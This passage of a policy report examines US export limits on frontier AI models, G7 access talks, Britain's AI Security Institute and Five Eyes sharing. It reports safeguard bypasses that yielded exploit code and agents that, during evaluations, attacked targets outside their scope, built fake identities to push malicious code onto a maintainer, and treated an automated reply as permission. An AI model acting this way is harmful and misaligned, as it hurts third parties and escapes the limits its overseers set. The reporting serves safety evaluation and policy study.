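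Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal basis plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology even if access to the model does not. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters could not block them. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

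### The bypass and the objections

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Officials also feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse the models. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

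Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result, although it also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's test of the other models is right, shutting down Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from carrying out the reported attack.

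Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the filters kept the public from using the strongest hacking system on the market. A small gap in the filters might have led to a larger one, which was a better reason for the government to worry than that one exploit. But this risk does not justify a ban based on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same prompts.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statutory process with clear rules and objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government also published no criteria for choosing the exempted organisations. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". According to the German Marshall Fund, more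 than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. The lack of any initial exception for allies is hard to defend on security grounds, since their cyber agencies already work closely with American ones.

The settlement strengthened the home state's position. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also rejects more harmless requests. It promised designated American agencies expanded early access to test new models and their safeguards, supported by company staff and computing power. The American government may already have had more than this evaluation access, since Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Allies received no comparable promise, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported on 2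 July that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access when it saw fit.

### The talks at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that, around the opening dinner, delegates raised with Lutnick a possible exemption that would let a limited number of "trusted partners" regain access to American frontier models. One diplomat said these could be countries or companies. If the partner were a country, its government might choose which agencies used the model, whereas with a list of companies, Washington would choose the users.

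The scheme was meant to help G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Nothing in the reports suggests that allied ministries would have received models for general government work, or received them at the same time as American agencies.

French President Emmanuel Macron led the push for access. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), he welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American companies could lose value if they abruptly cut off access, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, in remarks reported by The National (2026), argued that Europe and America share the risks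 because they use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems, so both gain when Europeans can safely use the best models.

The summit produced no agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the leaders' meeting with AI executives did not cover the directive. Macron said he had pleaded forcefully with the Americans not to keep the technology to themselves, though he may have done so outside that meeting.

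Nine days later, Lutnick exempted "trusted partners", a phrase he used for American organisations. In early July, the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos and was using an OpenAI cyber model in the meantime. Allies had to persuade Anthropic to offer access and the Commerce Department not to block it. Later that month, the German Marshall Fund was still calling for a transatlantic forum to settle such disputes.

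### Access as part of national defence

The University of Surrey draft paper *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. It first argues that attackers already benefit. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, although few intrusions succeeded and the operators had to check for invented results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65.

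Defenders can use the same skills. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about, and Google was able to get it patched before they exploited it. If a state loses access to the best models, its attackers may still reach them through stolen accounts, or use open models whose safeguards they have removed. The state could then have only weaker tools to defend itself against near-frontier attacks.

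Woodward and Rogoyski concede that this danger lies mostly in the future. The attacks they review relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and they think a country with little money gets more protection from fixing these than from training a model. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, does not need a frontier model. They attribute only commercial harm to the June shutdown itself, as businesses had built the models into their operations and had to stop mid-task. Access came back within weeks, which may make June look like an aberration, but Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

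For most countries, building a rival frontier model is unrealistic. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer, draws about five megawatts. Running an existing model on domestic computers is far cheaper, at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper recommends that important organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. It also recommends that they store the model's weights in their own country and regularly practise switching to it.

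Small states can pool their money to buy computing power that none could afford alone, as European countries do through the EuroHPC supercomputing programme. But about 70% of the national AI projects in an index that the paper cites have a foreign partner, usually an American one, and most of the chips are American designs. A country that hosts its models at home is still exposed to American export controls on new equipment, but it gains time, because the chips it already owns keep working after an export ban, whereas Fable 5 stopped working within hours.

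Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even a country as well equipped as Britain cannot buy continuous access to American models on its own, so its problem is mainly diplomatic. They want governments to negotiate standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exceptions for allies.

### Kimi K3 as a fallback

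The value of an open-weight fallback depends on how much worse it is than the model it replaces. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) helps measure that gap by comparing an open model with the leading American ones. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two government bodies published their findings on 23 July.

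One of the tests was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. The model has to develop an attack from each one. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Another test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines scores that Woodward and Rogoyski report with the American average on ExploitBench from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage.

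| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 did better than the previous best open-weight model, which scored 24% on ExploitBench, but the gap between it and the American models is too large to be due to chance. If Kimi K3 could achieve arbitrary code execution on more than about 7% of such tasks, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 41, assuming the tasks are independent. The network result is much less certain, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

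The evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. They gave Kimi K3 initial access to the network, which was deliberately vulnerable and, as The Decoder notes, had no active defenders. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

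For an ally that has lost Fable 5, Kimi K3 may be a better substitute than the scores suggest. Fable 5 refuses many legitimate security requests as a precaution, while a government running an open model can decide what to block. The assessment also measured building complete attacks, which is different work from finding and repairing flaws. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder. But for an ally that has lost Mythos 5, Kimi K3 looks like a poor substitute in the hardest work.

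The fallback also has political weaknesses. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, start-ups and large companies including Microsoft and Nvidia protested, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing future weights. A government can protect itself from both risks by keeping its own copy, but the copy will fall behind newer models, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run this model. The government would also have to trust a Chinese model with sensitive defensive work.

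### Terms that would make a guarantee credible

Allies had no notice in June. A 30-day notice period would have lasted longer than the suspension, and Anthropic could have built its new filter while foreign defenders kept working. But no government would promise to leave what it regards as a cyber weapon in foreign hands for a month. A workable agreement would need an exception for emergencies, and officials who believed Sacks's account would certainly have invoked it on 12 June, so the exception matters more than the notice period. It could expire after a week unless the home state showed the ally its evidence, and cover only the agency or company suspected of misuse.

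Published grounds for suspension would narrow it further. An ally that leaks the weights or misuses the model has given the home state a reason to cut it off. A weakness in the safeguards is different, because it makes the model dangerous in anyone's hands. An agreement could require the home state to suspend its own comparable users whenever it suspends an ally on that ground, so that a hasty decision would hurt the home state too. The rules could be public while evidence about a particular bypass stayed secret, much as De Mooy proposed for American reviews of new models.

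Allies had this protection by accident for the first two weeks of the suspension, because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. American customers lost the models too and had reason to complain, which may have hastened the reversal. If developers learn to verify nationality, the US government can cut off foreigners without affecting voters at home, as it did with Mythos 5 after 26 June.

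When notice expires, a continuity period would let named agencies keep using the existing version of a model, without upgrades, for specified defensive work while they move to a fallback. The period should last at least as long as the switch takes, and the rehearsals that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend would help show how long that is. The host would still have to obey American law, unless the ally had a sealed copy of the weights on its own territory.

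The agreement also has to bind the government. A company can offer notice in a contract, but it cannot ignore an export order. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court over an order to suspend its services, but a lawsuit can last longer than 19 days. Regulations are also a weak basis for an agreement. The Diffusion Rule gave 18 close allies preferential treatment on published terms, and the next administration dropped it four months later. An act of Congress or a treaty would be harder to undo.

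Even a treaty lasts only while both sides prefer to keep it. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, so American developers depend on allies too. An agreement that tied access to models to those supplies would make a sudden cut-off harmful to the United States, but a dispute over one could then disrupt the other. Woodward and Rogoyski expect allies to build costly duplicate systems if assurances stay weak, as Europe did with Galileo because it could not fully rely on GPS.

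These terms all protect use that has already begun. To get early operational access, an ally would also need a term that sets when it receives each new model relative to when American agencies do.

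## Britain's AI Security Institute and its access to American models

Britain has had early access to American frontier models since the winter of 2023–24, but only to test them. Developers voluntarily let its AI Security Institute (AISI) examine many of the leading models before release. AISI had no legal power to require access, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of those developers to make it wait until American officials had finished their own tests.

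### From Downing Street to pre-release testing

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park as the AI Safety Institute, its original name. By February 2024, the institute had taken on 23 more researchers and begun testing models before their release.

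On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States signed an agreement between their two institutes. AISI said the institutes had committed to testing advanced models jointly, sharing research and access to models, and exchanging staff. Later that year they together tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They were still working together in July 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3.

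Companies gave AISI access to their models voluntarily. In September 2025 AISI described its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. By August 2026 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already questioned a system in which AISI could test only what companies agreed to show it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

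AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing. That sum probably covers several years, so it isn't directly comparable to the American centre's $10 million for a single year, though press accounts often put the two side by side. The Associated Press's eight-to-one ratio between the two bodies' funding implies that AISI spends roughly $80 million a year. On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

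### What AISI can do with a model

AISI has broader evaluation access than most outside testers. According to its *Incident Report*, it tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. Customers can't buy a model in that state, but testing one lets AISI measure what it could do for an attacker who had got past its safeguards. AISI also attacks the safeguards directly. In the spring of 2026, its red team, the staff who simulate attackers, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

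AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot stop a release, and it does not formally label models safe or unsafe. Developers don't tell it how they trained their models. The published arrangements cover testing and research, and give British ministries no right to use an unreleased model for their own work. The nearest thing to operational use in AISI's public record is a July 2026 exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search the institute's own research platform for faulty settings. Those models may well have been on sale already.

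Testing can still produce knowledge that a government needs. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and AISI published its findings six days later. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts at the 32-step network attack that AISI later set Kimi K3, and was the first model to complete it. On 15 April ministers cited the tests in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The tests gave British firms an early warning, but not a tool for repairing their networks.

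AISI usually sees a model only shortly before release. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter dated 29 November that governments risk learning about new capabilities late because companies use their strongest models internally for long periods. Much of the letter's evidence on AI research inside the companies came from the companies' own estimates. AISI therefore depends on their goodwill even to learn how long they had a model before giving it access.

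### Autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In an announcement quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the company described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the American government to add domestic and international partners. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was the first developer to withhold a major model from the AI Security Institute before launch, and that comparable American bodies had received it for testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some in Britain feared only the American government would review frontier models in future.

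Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, about the matter that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him explaining that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. In a passage quoted by Mint, he wrote that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a more modest claim than saying that AISI has regular access to every important model.

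On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. In its public statement, the British government mentioned only continued close cooperation.

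If the policy was for American testers to go first, it may well have applied to every model. AISI could still have tested GPT-6 Astra before release if the Americans finished in time. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had also had access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But if the policy was to keep foreign testers out until a model is on the market, it was new in September.

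On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) said the change freed American developers to give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it a big win for Britain. A British minister said that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That testing is welcome news for AISI but weak evidence of the reversal, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

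Better evidence came in December, when AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. OpenAI had supplied the model without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, so AISI clearly had special access again. It is less clear whether that access began before release, or whether Anthropic has resumed giving AISI its newest models.

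| Claim | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, in writing |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director and its published results |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make AISI wait | Unnamed American and British officials |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody; Politico reported only that it appeared to have complied |
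| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph reported it; the White House and the two companies did not immediately comment |
| AISI had special access to GPT-6.2 Astra by December | AISI's published results |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Nobody has published the date of the request itself. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 under the same policy, the interruption had begun by 1 September and lasted at least 40 days.

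### The American case for going first

A model that can find unknown flaws in common software is dangerous to everyone who runs that software. American agencies have good reason to want their own systems repaired before more people can use the model, and each new tester adds to the risk of a leak. A wait of a few weeks would do Britain little harm, as long as AISI still had time to test the model before its public release.

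A rule that American officials go first allows pre-release testing in Britain only if the American review ends early enough or the company delays its release. The review could easily use up the available time. If a company has a model ready for testing 45 days before release and American officials take the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI has 15 days left. If the model is ready only 30 days before release, a full American review leaves AISI no time, although nobody has formally excluded it.

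Outside testing carries risks. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study of the access developers give external evaluators. Louise Marie Hurel, one of the study's three authors, warned that state-sponsored hackers could exploit this access, and that the risks remain "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Her point applies to any evaluator, and AISI had an accident soon afterwards. During a routine test in late July, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

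AISI disclosed the incident within about a week and has since tightened the security of its evaluations, though it acknowledges that it has more to do. American officials could reasonably cite the incident as grounds for stricter conditions on AISI's tests. But it is a poor argument for favouring American testers, because agents also broke into real organisations during evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Rules on internet access and monitoring would reduce this danger wherever the tester is based.

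The stated aim of securing American systems also doesn't require AISI to wait. American agencies could look for flaws in their networks while British testers studied the same model, without either slowing the other down. The only remaining security argument for the delay is the risk of leaks or accidents. That risk is serious for a model that can attack widely used software, but the White House has published no evidence that AISI leaked anything.

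The American administration may also have had political motives. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that viewpoint, a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. The administration gave neither reason. But as long as Britain's access depends on American goodwill, a dispute unrelated to model safety could end it.

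### What a second tester adds

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is a good example of useful work by a second national tester. The July incident and similar ones at the developers had involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build on or install. AISI wanted to know whether Astra, OpenAI's next model, would also carry out such attacks when told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. To avoid another accident, it used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, including the websites and people the tested model believes it is dealing with. The testers switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the method.

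Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

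The percentages don't predict how often the model would attack real targets. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The comparison between models is more informative, since all three faced the same kind of exercise and the newest did worst.

AISI used a failure in its own laboratory to design a test for the next model within weeks. A tester without that experience might not have looked for the problem. Nobody outside government can tell whether American reviewers missed it, because their centre has stopped publishing its assessments. AISI's results therefore do not prove that a second tester finds what the first overlooked, but they show that the public can learn of a danger from AISI when the American centre publishes nothing. However, AISI published on 28 September, more than three weeks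 after OpenAI began releasing the model, which was too late for the public to debate whether OpenAI should release it.

A second tester is most useful when it catches flaws the first one misses. Suppose the American testers miss a fraction *m*₁ of a model's serious flaws and the British testers miss a fraction *m*₂. If the flaws each team misses are unrelated, a fraction *m*₁ × *m*₂ escapes both, so when each team misses 30%, only 9% go undetected. If both teams miss exactly the same flaws, the figure stays at 30% and the second test adds nothing. The real figure is probably in between. Institutes in several countries, including the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which saves effort but may also lead them to miss the same flaws. Britain therefore contributes most when AISI invents its own tests, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

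Having AISI as a second tester also protects against the American government finding a flaw and keeping quiet about it, since the American president cannot dismiss AISI's director. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than the American centre. If he is right, a policy that delays AISI's access means the stronger of the two teams starts testing later.

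AISI's independence has limits, though. It works with British security agencies and shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne complained that AISI had left his committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay reflects badly on AISI, whose claim to legitimacy rests partly on answering to an elected parliament. AISI also needs the companies to keep supplying models, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. There is no sign that it gave in to this pressure in September, since it published the damaging results on GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico revealed the White House's request.

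### Expertise without a legal claim

Developers have a reason to cooperate with AISI because its testers are skilled at finding weaknesses that the companies can then fix easily. But that skill could not prevent the interruption. The 2024 agreement included shared access to models, but it was between two technical institutes, and the reported request came from the White House. The request was apparently not a legal order, but developers had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion. They had seen in June how quickly the American government could shut down a model, and Britain could make no comparable threat.

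It is also unclear why AISI regained access. Its reputation, British lobbying or the companies' own wishes may have helped, but nobody involved has publicly explained the decision. An ally that doesn't know why it regained access cannot easily tell what would cause it to lose access again.

Some critics want Britain to give AISI legal powers. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, suggested that Britain make transparency a condition of operating there. Ministers have been more cautious. In October they were considering a law to make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham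 House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). This would be a much weaker power than a right to test.

A British testing law would help most with models that companies want to sell in Britain, because the government could block their sale. It would have given Britain little power over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, and would give it even less over a model that a company used only in its own offices in California. If Washington forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to choose between disobeying its home government and giving up British customers, and most would probably give up the customers. Britain would need a promise from the American government, as well as a legal duty on the companies, to have a reliable right to access.

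Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI rely less on early access. They want it to make Inspect an industry standard, help British firms become trusted evaluators, and develop ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. These are sensible ways to use AISI's talent and would give other countries more reason to work with it, but the British government could not use them to find out what an unreleased American model can do.

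That loss would hurt Britain's defences more than its economic position, because AISI's access is only for testing. After AISI's December results, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. If AISI had waited longer for the model, that advice would have come later, while attackers' tools kept improving.

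Burnham has tried to turn AISI's expertise into diplomatic influence. He wants the G20 countries to agree principles in 2027 that include independent verification of AI development, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he is also opening AISI's capabilities to other countries and asking companies to work with it on new standards. If many countries came to rely on AISI's tests, Washington would offend all of them by ending its access to American models, which would give Britain more bargaining power. But a British institute that tested American models for many countries would also look more like the foreign oversight that, on McBride's account, Washington wants to avoid.

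## The Five Eyes as a closed group of recipients

The United Kingdom, like most other allies, negotiates alone for access to American models. The United States could instead admit several allies under one set of rules, and the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, might be a suitable group. The members' agencies have vetted staff, secure networks and decades of practice in handling each other's secrets, so they could start sharing models without first arguing over who belongs.

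### How the five countries share secrets

The alliance grew out of an agreement, now known as UKUSA, that Britain and the United States signed on 5 March 1946. It covers signals intelligence, the work of intercepting foreign communications and breaking their codes. Each side agreed to share its results at every stage, from raw intercepts to translated messages. Both sides had to consent to any exception, and they intended to keep exceptions to a minimum. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. An NSA text reproduced by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, calls these later members "Second Parties". Countries outside the group are third parties.

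The partners also need common rules for protecting what they receive. Terms from 1950 for military information, published by the US State Department, required Britain to guard American material according to its classification, use it in production only for military purposes, and get American consent before passing it to a third nation. This consent requirement is an example of originator control, which lets the country that supplied a secret decide who else may see it. Governments also control which individuals see secrets through security clearances, which require a background check before a person is trusted with secrets up to a certain level. The exchange works only if the partners trust each other's checks.

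These habits would help with restricted AI models. If a model finds hundreds of software flaws, the recipient has to keep them secret from attackers until the software's makers fix them. The Five Eyes' cyber agencies already exchange such information about threats. A new group would have to agree on classifications, vetting and secure facilities before it could do the same.

Sharing access to a model differs from sharing intelligence in three ways. First, the partner governments own the intelligence they exchange, but a private company owns the model, so an ally needs both the company and its home state to agree. Second, intelligence partners trade because each can listen from places the others can't easily reach. Most frontier developers are American, so the other four countries would have to offer something else in return for access, such as testing or sites for data centres. Third, the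 United States can't take back a decoded message once Britain has read it, so originator control over intelligence depends on trust. The host of a model can enforce that control by closing an account.

The 1946 UKUSA agreement's rule on exceptions would be a great improvement for the allies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted alone when it cut off all foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under a similar rule, partners would receive each new model unless both sides agreed to withhold it. An American government would probably insist on an emergency exception, but it would at least have to explain why it was using the exception.

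### OpenAI's briefings and the June warning

In April 2026, OpenAI began briefing Five Eyes members on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, "to get them vetted and signed up", according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. That same week, the company demonstrated the model to about 50 cyber defenders from across the US federal government. Axios does not report whether any Five Eyes member completed vetting and sign-up.

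OpenAI offered the technology in tiers. One version, with strong safeguards, was for wide release. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI had launched in February, vetted defenders could apply for a version that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. The access was operational but limited to defensive work. OpenAI chose who received it, and a ministry that signed up would have gained no right to the next model.

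Two months later the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), dated 22 June. It predicts that frontier models will transform both attack and defence within months. The six signatories, two of them from the United States (CISA and the NSA), urged company boards to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten controls on who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They also wanted defenders to use AI, since attackers were already doing so.

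The advice came ten days after the export directive, when nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The US government had taken two of the strongest defensive tools away from its partners' organisations, and its agencies were now joining those partners in telling the same organisations to defend themselves with AI. The statement mentions neither the directive nor any plan to share models. This may only be because none of the signatories controls export policy. Still, it shows that the alliance's cooperation on threats had little to do with access to the technology behind them.

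Officials told Axios that the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models partly explained the urgency of the warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Fugu Ultra, a product from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that switches between publicly available models. Sakana advertises it as free of export-control risk. The claim that it matches Mythos comes from Sakana itself. But if such products come close to Mythos, a closed group that keeps American models to itself will protect its lead for less time.

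### A promise of timely access

The five countries' home affairs and security ministers went further when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The UK government published the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) two days later. An earlier *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué* (2024), published by New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), already had a section on the national security risks of AI. In the new text, as it appears on the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) page, the ministers commit to working with industry on shared priorities, including "enabling timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security".

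This is the closest the alliance has come to a joint policy on access, but the sentence names no recipients, sets no deadline and does not specify whether "access" means testing a model or working with it. The ministers committed to collaborate with companies, so the United States did not promise to let American companies share anything. The stated purpose is close to the one for trusted partners in Trump's June executive order, which suggests that the ministers had cyber defence in mind and perhaps hoped to use the order's procedure. The text does not cover general government work.

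The ministers also compared lessons from national exercises in which officials had rehearsed an AI emergency, and discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. If all five governments used the same list of characteristics, an ally could predict which models the United States would restrict and prepare its own secure facilities for them.

Within a month of the promise, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and Politico had reported that the White House wanted AISI to wait for American testers. A senior American official defended the order of testing by saying that the developers were American companies, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. On this view, membership of the Five Eyes gives Britain no claim to test a model at the same time as the home state.

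### What each partner can use

Australia is the clearest case of a Five Eyes member other than the United States obtaining a restricted model for its own work. On 3 June, Australian time, Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos Preview to organisations in 15 more countries. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that the organisations included the Australian government. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, welcomed the decision.

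| Country | Publicly reported access | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The NSA uses Mythos, reportedly also against foreign adversaries | Operational |
| United Kingdom | AISI tests many models before release | Evaluation |
| Australia | Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to security agencies and infrastructure operators in June | Operational, for cyber defence |
| Canada | OpenAI began Five Eyes briefings in April | Briefing; use unconfirmed |
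| New Zealand | OpenAI began Five Eyes briefings in April | Briefing; use unconfirmed |

Canada and New Zealand may have more access than the table shows. Information Age repeats a Financial Times list of countries in the June expansion that includes France, Germany, Japan and eight others. Australia brings the total to twelve of the fifteen, so Canada and New Zealand could be among the remaining three. British agencies may also use restricted models for work they don't disclose.

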